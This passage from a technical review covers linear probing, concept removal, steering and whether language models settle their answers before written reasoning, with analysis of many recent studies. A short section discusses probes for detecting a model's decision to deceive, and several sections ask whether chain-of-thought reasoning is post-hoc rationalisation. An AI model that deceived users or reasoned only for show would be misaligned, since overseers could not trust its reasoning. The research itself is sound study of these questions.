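| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detects the start of a phrase with accuracy 26 points above the baseline, yet removing that information does not lower the model's word accuracy. For named entities, the probe is only 7 points above the baseline, but removal lowers word accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. This is weak evidence by itself, because with six properties a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

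The properties also rank in the same order by damage as by number of deleted directions, which runs from 738 down to 22. INLP deletes more directions per round when a property has more classes, so the ranking by damage partly reflects how finely the researchers divided the labels. The comparison with random removal is more informative. It gives good evidence that word prediction depends on part of speech, but little evidence that it depends on grammatical links, because only 30 directions remained in that case and random removal did almost as much damage.

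Elazar and colleagues then supplied the correct tags as extra inputs to the word-prediction layer and trained it further. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 74% for grammatical links, so INLP had removed other information along with the links.

Deleting information about phrase boundaries from the final vectors tests only whether the word-prediction layer uses it. Earlier layers may still have used it.

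### What else the removal takes away

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on the wrong feature even when the right one separates the classes perfectly. We can see why with four points (a, b), where the probe has to predict the sign of a:

- Positive: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- Negative: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

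The first coordinate alone separates the two classes, with the nearest points at distance 1 from the boundary. But a classifier that maximises this distance will choose the weights (1, 1), which increase it to about 1.41. The points nearest the original boundary happen to have matching signs in both coordinates, so using the second coordinate as well puts them further from the new boundary.

Suppose the model's own classifier reads only b. Deleting the probe's direction turns each point into ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). The second coordinate becomes 0 for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the classifier can no longer classify them. Amnesic probing would count this loss as evidence that the model used a, but the classifier depends on a only after the deletion, which mixes the two coordinates.

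Kumar, Tan and Sharma found the same failure in trained networks. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise contradictions between sentences, using training examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so that the classifier could not learn to rely on negation. Removing negation with INLP should therefore not have harmed the classifier. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

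Newer removal methods are more precise. Mean projection deletes only the direction between the two class means, and LEACE uses a formula to calculate which directions to delete instead of training a series of probes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared both with INLP on three tasks. On two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than INLP, so those INLP results can't show whether the model uses the removed information. Neither newer method had this problem.

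In the four-point example, mean projection deletes a and leaves b alone because the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). But if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each appeared twice in the sample, the means would be about (1.67, 0.33) and (−1.67, −0.33), and mean projection would delete part of b as well. A better removal method can't compensate for data in which the two properties are correlated.

### The best probe is not the best steering direction

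A researcher can also add a direction to the model's vectors while it runs, instead of deleting one. This is called steering. A probe's weights may not be the best direction to add, because the direction that best detects a label may differ from the one along which the classes differ.

Suppose each vector is (s + n, n), where s is the label, ±1, and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which recovers s exactly, but the class means differ only in the first coordinate. If the later layers read only the first coordinate, a step of length 1 along the mean difference changes their input by 1, while a step of the same length along the probe's direction changes it by 0.71. If the later layers instead subtract the noise as the probe does, the probe's direction has the larger effect. The effect of steering therefore depends on how the later layers read the vector,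 which the probe's accuracy does not measure.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two uses in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They worked with a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ describes how the vectors vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction avoids within-class noise, as the best probe did in the example. As λ grows, it approaches the plain mean difference.

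A strong push along any direction will change a model's output somehow. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions using pushes with equal side effects, measured as the average KL divergence between next-token probabilities with and without the push on 200 unrelated sentences.

The truthfulness data were questions with true and false answers, and the sentiment data were restaurant and business reviews. For both concepts in all three models, probing worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, much nearer the mean difference. In a test across ten layers, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 cases.

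How much this mattered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two directions worked about equally well, and a direction between them worked 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage came from using different kinds of text for probing and steering. When the texts matched, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third, although directions nearer the mean difference still worked better for steering.

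A third experiment steered the three models along the "unknown" direction, which points from questions they could answer to questions they could not. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points. The larger increase therefore comes from something specific to the "unknown" direction, though this doesn't show that the models normally use that direction when they abstain.

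These results concern directions calculated from a formula, so a probe trained in the usual way might behave differently. Most of the analyses also used a single layer per model.

In other cases, researchers could decode a label but found no reliable way to use it to steer the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly. It could predict from the vectors whether an answer would be correct, but none of seven ways of choosing a direction consistently improved accuracy. One trained intervention did no better than a random direction on 12 held-out tasks. The tests were small, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) includes a useful control for such failures, a direction optimised directly for its effect on the output. If that direction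 also fails, the problem may be with adding a single direction rather than with how it was chosen.

Steering results also depend on how success is measured. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control from steering with probe directions, but it measures control by the probe's own output. Adding αw to a vector h raises the probe's score by α|w|², whatever the rest of the model does, so success by this measure is close to guaranteed.

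### Prominent features and important ones

Researchers often choose features to test by finding the directions in which the vectors vary most. This favours some features over others that matter just as much to the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer was a linear function of the input, and the other was a complicated non-linear function. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both with a linear classifier. Yet in the vectors entering that layer, the linear function explained over 50% of the variance and the non-linear one about 5%.

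A plot along the directions of greatest variance showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no sign of the hard one. The last layer can easily compensate for this imbalance. If each feature lay along its own direction, weights about 3.2 times as large for the hard feature would offset a tenfold difference in variance.

A linear probe with the right labels would find both features, because the network reads them linearly, but researchers might not think to look for the hard one. The bias affects capacity for a fixed labelling more than it affects probes, because this capacity falls when a distinction is small compared with the other variation in the vectors.

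Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn simple features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Non-linear features can also take several forms that are not linearly related, which spreads their variance over more directions.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how a system can use information that no simple decoder could find. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them at any step. But such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and a language model's final readout needs information in a linear format.

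### The part of a representation available for report and reasoning

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's representation of a concept into two parts and tests the effect of each. Its title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once. Most of the experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

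The method finds a direction for each token t in the vocabulary at each layer:

v(t) = Jᵀ w(t)

Here w(t) is the token's readout weights, and J is the effect of a small change at that layer on the final vectors at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. Moving a vector along v(t) should therefore make the model more likely to produce t at some point, though not necessarily as the next token. In the study, the J-space is the set of vectors that can be built by adding a few of these v(t) directions with nonnegative weights.

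One experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. Replacing the vector's component along the "spider" direction with an equally large component along the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6.

For 90 questions of this kind, the researchers also computed a probe direction for the middle step as a difference of averages, without using the J-space. They split each probe direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to match the new middle step in 61% of cases. Swapping only the remainder did so in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. So most of the remainder's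 effect depended on later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

The difference was even larger when the model had to name something it was thinking of. In this task, the J-space part had a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it brought the new item into the model's top five outputs 59% of the time, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. This result is less surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

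The study also shows that a model can use a decodable label for some tasks and not for others. The model read a passage in Spanish and then did one of several tasks, while the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French instead of Spanish. When asked to name a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" was readable in the vectors at similar rates in all these tasks. The results were consistent across the eight passages.

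Continuing in Spanish requires information about the language, so the model must get it from somewhere other than the swapped direction. A probe for Spanish could be perfectly accurate without showing which of these tasks depends on the direction it found.

The character count from the earlier work on line breaks behaved similarly. When Sonnet 4.5 only continued a passage with a fixed line width, number words were almost absent from the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the prompt asked for the length of a line, number words appeared there, and the same swap changed one answer from 46 to 65.

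To test more broadly whether the model uses J-space directions, the researchers deleted the ten most active ones at each position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. The strongest deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but had almost no effect on classifying sentiment or finding answers in a given text. This is better evidence than a swap that the model normally uses these directions, because it shows that the model does worse on two-step questions without them. However, the method covers only concepts with single-token names, so some of what it assigns to the remainder may belong in the J-space.

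### Can an intervention create a state that the model never reaches?

Coordinate c in the opening example was zero on every real text, yet changing it had a larger effect than changing b. Researchers running a steering experiment could find such a direction and wrongly conclude that the model uses it when processing real text. The weekday circle poses a similar risk, because moving a vector to a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday puts it where Gupta and colleagues found almost no natural examples.

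A strong intervention can also mislead, even along a direction that the model does use. Lampinen and colleagues warn that it can overwhelm the other causes of a behaviour, making one contributor look like the only one.

Sadeghi and Becker limited the side effect that a push along a direction could have on unrelated text, which rules out directions that work only by disrupting the model in general. Random directions with the same side effect show how much of a change any push would cause. But Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that two pushes with equal side effects on unrelated text may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

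Researchers can also replace a value with one from a real input instead of pushing the vector further in some direction. The swaps between Spanish and French do this, which keeps each value closer to its normal range. The combination is still unnatural, since a Spanish passage would not come with an internal label of French when a model reads ordinary text. Some unnaturalness is unavoidable, because two features that always occur together explain the model's behaviour equally well until a researcher separates them.

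Editing the input text avoids creating artificial internal states. Kumar, Tan and Sharma did this in a synthetic task where the concept was sentence length, which they changed by adding or removing words. For most concepts, though, nobody knows how to edit the text so that only the concept changes. Rewriting a review to make it positive also changes its words, and often its length and topic, so a change in the model's output could come from any of these.

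## Can separability show what a model has decided before it answers?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Several studies from 2026 report signals of the answer before the model has written any reasoning, such as a hyperplane that separates the questions it will answer "yes" from those it will answer "no". Whether these signals show that the model had already made up its mind and that the reasoning was for show depends on what counts as a decision.

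### What would count as a decision

A latent decision state fixes which answer a model will give before the model writes it. To establish that a model has one, a researcher needs evidence for four claims:

- The state predicts the model's own answer, including when that answer is wrong.
- It predicts the answer better than the input text does.
- From a definite moment on, the answer it predicts stays the same.
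- Changing the state changes the answer.

If a model gets every question right, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same label, so we need questions it gets wrong to tell which of the two a hidden state tracks.

Before the reasoning starts, the model computes all its vectors from the prompt, so they cannot contain anything about the answer that the prompt lacks. A powerful enough text classifier would therefore always do as well as the probe. A simple text classifier, like the one Garg used as a floor, is a useful baseline. Prompts that leave the answer open provide an even better test. If a model samples its tokens at random and answers "yes" in half of its runs on a prompt, its state at the end of the prompt contains no information about which answer a given run will produce.

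If a model's state favours "yes" now and "no" three sentences later, the model is only leaning towards an answer. To show that it has decided, the prediction has to hold from a definite moment onward.

### How separability rises and falls during reasoning

Chun and colleagues tracked capacity token by token through a model's written reasoning. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open-weight model, 256 logical expressions like "(True and False) or (True xor True)", where "xor" is true when exactly one input is true. Each expression is a tree of 31 operations, called nodes. The lowest nodes combine given values, and every other node combines the results of two child nodes.

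The model solved the nodes one at a time, and for each node it wrote a header, a "Logic" line with the values to combine, and a "Result" line. It reached the right final answer for 254 trees (99.2%) and got every node right for 251. When it had to answer immediately, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chun and colleagues took one vector per tree from layer 20 at the end of each of these markers. They grouped the 256 vectors by the correct value of one chosen node and calculated two-class capacity with the cone formula for N*. The last marker ends at the colon after "Result", just before the model writes "True" or "False".

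A node's capacity rose while the model worked on that node, peaked just before the result, and then fell almost to the random baseline, which is about 0.016 for 256 vectors with meaningless labels. When the model later solved the parent node, the child's capacity rose again to a lower peak. The accuracy of linear probes on the same vectors also peaked at the result, but it stayed above 90% while the model solved the next two nodes.

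The first rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15, at the header and the logic line, and had spread to all layers by the result marker. Capacity then fell quickly in the middle layers but stayed high for longer in the early ones.

A second task replaced the logical values with facts in prose. Each item described an applicant, as if for a loan, in a short paragraph with some irrelevant details, and listed criteria such as an age of at least 40 and an income of at least $60,000. The model judged whether the applicant met each of four criteria, combined those judgments in pairs with AND or OR, and then combined the two results. In another version, it wrote its reasoning in free prose, with only a short label at the start of each line.

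| Task (256 items each) | Model | Final answer right | Every step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic trees | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 254 | 251 |
| Logic trees | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 248 | 242 |
| Logic trees | gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 170 |
| Eligibility, fixed format | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 256 | 256 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 213 | 197 |
| Eligibility, free prose | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 166 | 111 |

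Capacity rose, fell and rose again in all six settings, so the pattern doesn't depend on one model or on the rigid format. However, all the tasks have a fixed tree of steps, and Chun and colleagues leave larger models and open-ended problems, such as competition mathematics, to future work.

### Is low-capacity information still ready for use?

Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained a value, and high capacity as a sign that the value is ready for use. On their account, the model makes a value separable when the value is needed, then clears it away to save room in the residual stream.

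However, a linear probe also uses a flat boundary. If it recovers a node's value with 90% accuracy, the next component of the model could in principle recover the value as accurately with the same weights. A value can therefore have low capacity and still be usable by the next component.

They also suggest that the model rotates a value out of the subspace it uses for computation. The separating direction does change, since a node's direction while the model solves it is mostly at right angles to its direction when the model recalls it. But a change of direction alone can't lower capacity, so the difference between true and false must also have shrunk relative to the other variation in the vectors.

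The word "decay" is also misleading here, because each new token starts from its own embedding and gets everything else through attention. When capacity for node 5 falls as the model moves on to node 6, the model has produced new vectors that contain less information about node 5's value. The old vectors are unchanged, and attention can still read them. To explain the fall, it is enough to suppose that attention brings in node 5's value when it is relevant.

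This explanation does not require the model to run short of dimensions, and the study offers little evidence that it does. Both estimates of the vectors' dimension stayed around 10 throughout the reasoning, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Chun and colleagues report that the more strongly a parent's step attended to a child's result, the higher the child's capacity was, with a correlation of 0.72. They suggest that the model attends preferentially to values that are still separable. But they measured capacity at the attending position, so attention may have caused the high capacity by bringing the child's value to that position.

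### Computing a value or about to write it

The first peak comes just before the model writes "True" or "False". The readout has to pick one of those two words from the vector at that point, so we would expect a peak there however the model arrived at the result. At that marker, the separating directions for all nodes also point the same way, which is consistent with a shared direction for the next word.

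The second peak is more informative because the model is then working on the parent. But in the standard format the model also writes the child's value on the parent's logic line, so Chun and colleagues ran versions that hid this value. In one, the model wrote only the children's numbers, as in "[05] and [06]", and in another it replaced the whole expression with 15 asterisks. The children's capacity still rose in both. It also rose in the eligibility task when asterisks hid the logic of the combined steps, and the model still got all 256 items right.

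The vectors seem to hold the two children's values separately, as computing the parent's result would require. A vector containing only the parent's result could also make each child's value somewhat separable, because the two are correlated. If the children's values are independent and equally likely to be true or false, the result of "and" or "or" matches a given child 75% of the time, and the result of "xor" matches it half the time. With equal numbers of each operator, the overall match is 67%. But if the vector held only the parent's result, the separating directions for the left and right child should be similar. Chun and colleagues found that these directions were consistent across the tree and pointed slightly away from each other.

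A figure caption in the appendix goes further and calls this separability "functionally necessary" for computing the parent's value. None of the paper's experiments changes the model's vectors, so none can show necessity. The separability persists when the text is hidden.

### Correct values or the model's own values?

Chun and colleagues labelled every node with its correct value. The main model got each node right in at least 251 of the 256 trees, so using the model's own values instead would change at most five labels per node. The capacity curves would look almost the same, so they can't show whether the vectors represent the correct value or the value the model has concluded.

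The less accurate runs could help to distinguish the model's answer from the correct one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave 90 wrong final answers in the eligibility task. Researchers could group its existing vectors by the model's answers instead of the correct ones and compare the two capacities on those 90 items, without a new experiment on the model.

Chun and colleagues take their results as evidence that written reasoning is active computation rather than a rationalisation of an answer the model already had. The drop from 99% to 59% without reasoning supports this more strongly than the geometry does, and it comes from a task that is hard to do in one step.

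### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used the model's own answers as labels. They tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They took the vector at the last token before the reasoning and used the difference between the class means to predict the final answer. For 50 correctly answered questions per model and task, they also replaced the model's reasoning with three dots, or with a subtly altered version that implied the opposite answer.

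| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

These probes seem to track the model's own answers rather than the correct ones. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 67% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.988. A probe that tracked the correct answers would have scored much lower, unless most of the "errors" were responses that the researchers couldn't parse.

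It is less clear whether the probes predict the answer better than a classifier trained only on the question's text would. In one anachronism question, a character at the battle of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. A text classifier could learn that "iPhone" tends to go with "yes", and Cox and colleagues report no such baseline.

The last column of the table also suggests that the early answer is not a settled decision. On anachronisms, where the early probes did almost perfectly, misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues call the early answer defeasible, meaning that later text can overturn it.

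Even when early probes predict a model's answer poorly, that doesn't show that the model needs its reasoning, either. On logical deduction, the probes' AUROC was as low as 0.69, but replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers. The model may have worked out the answer in the few tokens after the probe's position.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different choice: whether a model calls an external tool, such as a search engine. Before Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B wrote any reasoning, linear probes predicted this choice with an AUROC above 0.9 on two benchmarks. The probes' accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and returned to nearly perfect by the end. Their early and late predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases.

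The prompt alone may reveal much of this choice. Each prompt lists the available tools, and in one benchmark the list can be empty, leaving the model nothing to call. In the other benchmark, the "no call" cases are prompts whose tools don't match the request. Without a text baseline, we can't tell how much of the AUROC reflects the model's choice rather than the prompt.

*Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that decides whether to intervene or abstain. Before the model reasoned, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier that saw only the text reached 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error, so the probe may have found little that wasn't already in the text. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. When the model had to decide without reasoning, a probe at the same position in the prompt reached 0.997, against 0.621 for the text classifier.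 In that case, however, the model was about to write its decision, so the high score may mostly reflect the next few words.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, and found that how early probes could predict the final answer depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted the answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while another language model that read only the reasoning could not identify it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the other model started near chance and improved together.

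In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. The model reconsidered or backtracked less than half as often in these traces as in the others, so reconsidering and backtracking seem to reflect real uncertainty to some extent.

Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's vector and then classify the weighted combination. Ordinary linear probes on single vectors stayed near chance at every layer and position they tried. The answer is therefore recoverable from the vectors so far taken together, but the result doesn't support the idea that a single vector separates the answers at each step. The questions are also easy, and a model that has memorized a fact may carry it in its vectors from the start, whether or not it has settled on an answer.

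According to Chun and colleagues, two 2025 studies, one by Afzal and colleagues and the other by Zhang and colleagues, found that a linear probe can often detect whether an intermediate step is correct long before the model writes it. Predicting success doesn't show that the model has already decided on an answer, because a probe could predict success from a state that marks the question as easy but doesn't contain the answer.

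### The final answer or the next word?

When a model compares several candidate answers, it names each of them in its reasoning. Just before it writes a name, its vector has to contain the information the readout uses to produce it. A probe trained to find the final answer could therefore succeed simply because the model is about to name that answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained two probes of the same kind at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. They examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one.

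For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was 96.6% accurate, against a baseline of 23.4%, and the final-answer probe was 22.1% accurate, against a baseline of 18.6%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer. A final-answer probe did work just before the model wrote its conclusion. Its accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer's name to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after.

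Low accuracy could also mean that the probe was too weak, so Han and colleagues added an artificial answer signal to the vectors. On the Qwen puzzles, the probe recovered this signal 97.5% of the time at full strength and 31.7% of the time at a tenth of that strength. The model's own answer signal, if there was one, must have been weaker than the full-strength artificial signal or in a form that this kind of probe misses.

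The result was the opposite when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with an attention probe over all the reasoning so far. The final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the next-mention probe beat it by 23. At positions before the model had referred to any option by letter, the final-answer probe still beat this baseline by 40 points. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so we can't tell from them which of these differences reversed the result. An attempt to match the conditions failed because some of the probes did not train properly.

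This MMLU experiment is the clearest test of whether a probe predicts the model's answer or the correct one. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. So an internal signal can predict the model's mistakes before the model writes its answer. However, the only baseline was always choosing the most common letter, and a text classifier trained on the model's answers might have predicted some of the same mistakes.

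### When does the answer stop changing?

Interrupting a model's reasoning can show when its answer settles. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic and science, and kept only traces in which reasoning clearly improved the answer.

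Confidence usually jumped in one step. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest gain from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. On average, it came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in the Gemma model and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset. Before this boundary, a model often gave other answers with high confidence.

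They also corrupted some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a mathematics competition. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted 20% of its numbers, 61% of the answers stayed the same. When they kept all the text and corrupted 20% of the numbers after the boundary, 95% stayed the same. When they corrupted 50% of the numbers instead, the shares fell to 27% and 72%.

The comparison is somewhat unequal because in the first case the model lost the rest of its reasoning, and with it the chance to notice an error. In the second case, corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so that text can still matter. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they have no effect on the answer. Their results show that the model can usually do without those steps, but not that it ignores them.

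A forced answer also measures something slightly different from a decision, because telling the model to answer immediately makes it compute an answer that it may not have already settled on. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) used forced answers too, and found that they often stabilised early, with many reasoning tokens generated after the answer last changed.

When the answer becomes available depends heavily on the task. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters solved grade-school maths problems. The correct answer was available after the first step in fewer than 4% of the problems they eventually got right, and accuracy rose gradually with each further step.

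Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to detect from the vectors whether an answer was final. Using the probes to stop the reasoning early reduced accuracy only slightly, but they usually missed the exact moment when the answer became final. On 500 maths problems, the probe fired at the boundary sentence in 27% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 4% of Qwen3-14B's.

### Changing the state to change the answer

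In all five of the main models that Cox and colleagues tested, steering along the probe direction changed more answers than steering along random directions at right angles to it. As the random steering got stronger, it changed about half of the answers, as we would expect if the model had started answering at random.

Some steered outputs contained false facts that supported the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the reasoning was correct but the conclusion did not follow from it. However, the researchers applied the push at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. As they acknowledge, part of the effect may therefore come from directly raising the score of "yes" or "no".

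They repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained specifically to reason. The early probe still had an AUROC above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along its direction changed hardly any answers compared with the random baseline. So a direction can predict an answer before the model starts reasoning without letting researchers control that answer.

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered tool calls in the same way, pushing throughout the reasoning. The strongest pushes reversed 11% to 79% of the choices, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the push. Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it still identified the request for the song but concluded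 that the correct action was to set the volume to 100.

On one benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool reversed 62% of its choices when it reasoned first and 29% when it did not. The higher rate with reasoning is hard to explain if the model had fixed its choice before it started reasoning. The reasoning may have amplified the effect of steering, or steering may have had more effect because it acted on more tokens.

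Researchers can also change which tool a model calls. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) averaged the vectors of two example requests for each tool, then steered the model along the difference between two tools' averages. This switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of new tool pairs across eight models.

Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned one candidate, Han and colleagues replaced its entire layer-20 vector with the vector from just before it mentioned another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a replacement. The test was exploratory, and later tokens could still attend to the unedited vectors at other positions, so the final answer may depend on information that the edit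 did not change.

### Decisions to deceive

Ideally, a deception probe would detect that a model has decided to mislead someone before it does so. This requires evidence for the same four claims, and the comparison with the input is especially important because researchers often use the prompt to make a model lie. In Jayabahu's game, the model lied exactly when the user claimed to be a rival, so a probe could predict every lie by detecting the word "rival", without detecting anything like an intention.

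Deception may also be rare in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags every deceptive answer but also 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 11 answers in every 1,000, and about 10 of those will be honest.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tests all four claims on the same state. A single experiment could do so if it used questions for which the possible explanations predict different results.

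Researchers would first have the model answer each question many times. They would keep the questions it usually gets wrong, because on these its answer can be distinguished from the correct one. They would also keep the questions on which it splits roughly evenly between two answers. On those, the prompt does not determine which answer the model gives in a particular run.

Next, they would interrupt each run after every sentence and let the model continue many times from that point, without forcing it to answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used similar resampling to trace how a range of possible behaviours narrows to one. If 10 of 20 continuations end in "yes" after the third sentence and all 20 do after the seventh, the answer probably settled between those two sentences. Even when all 20 continuations end in "yes", the true share of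 "no" could still be as high as 14% (with 95% confidence). If 100 continuations all agree, that limit falls to about 3%.

We would then use the resampled shares as labels to train a probe and measure capacity, at positions where the model is not about to name an answer. The baseline would be a classifier given the prompt and the reasoning so far, because the text may already reveal the answer by the seventh sentence. If the vectors predict the outcome better than this baseline, and continue to until the end of the run, the model has at least a stable internal signal of its answer.

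The last step would be to take two runs of the same question that are heading for different answers, swap the components of their vectors along the separating direction, and let each run continue unedited. The swap should cover all the positions so far, since attention might otherwise recover the old value from an unedited one. As controls, researchers would make the same swap between runs with the same answer, and also swap along random directions with equal side effects. Repeating the test with the rest of the reasoning held fixed would show whether the state affects the answer directly or only by changing what the model writes.

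For intermediate values, the logic trees of Chun and colleagues allow an even sharper test. If a child's separable value is what the model uses to compute the parent, exchanging "true" and "false" along that direction should change the parent's result in some cases and leave it alone in others:

| Operator | Other child | Effect of exchanging this child's value |
|---|---|---|
| and | True | Result changes |
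| and | False | No change |
| or | True | No change |
| or | False | Result changes |
| xor | Either | Result changes |

A direction that only made the word "True" more likely would push the result the same way in every row. If the results matched the table instead, the model would be using the value in its computation. The test would also work on nodes the model got wrong, where the results should match the table for the value the model reached, not the correct one.
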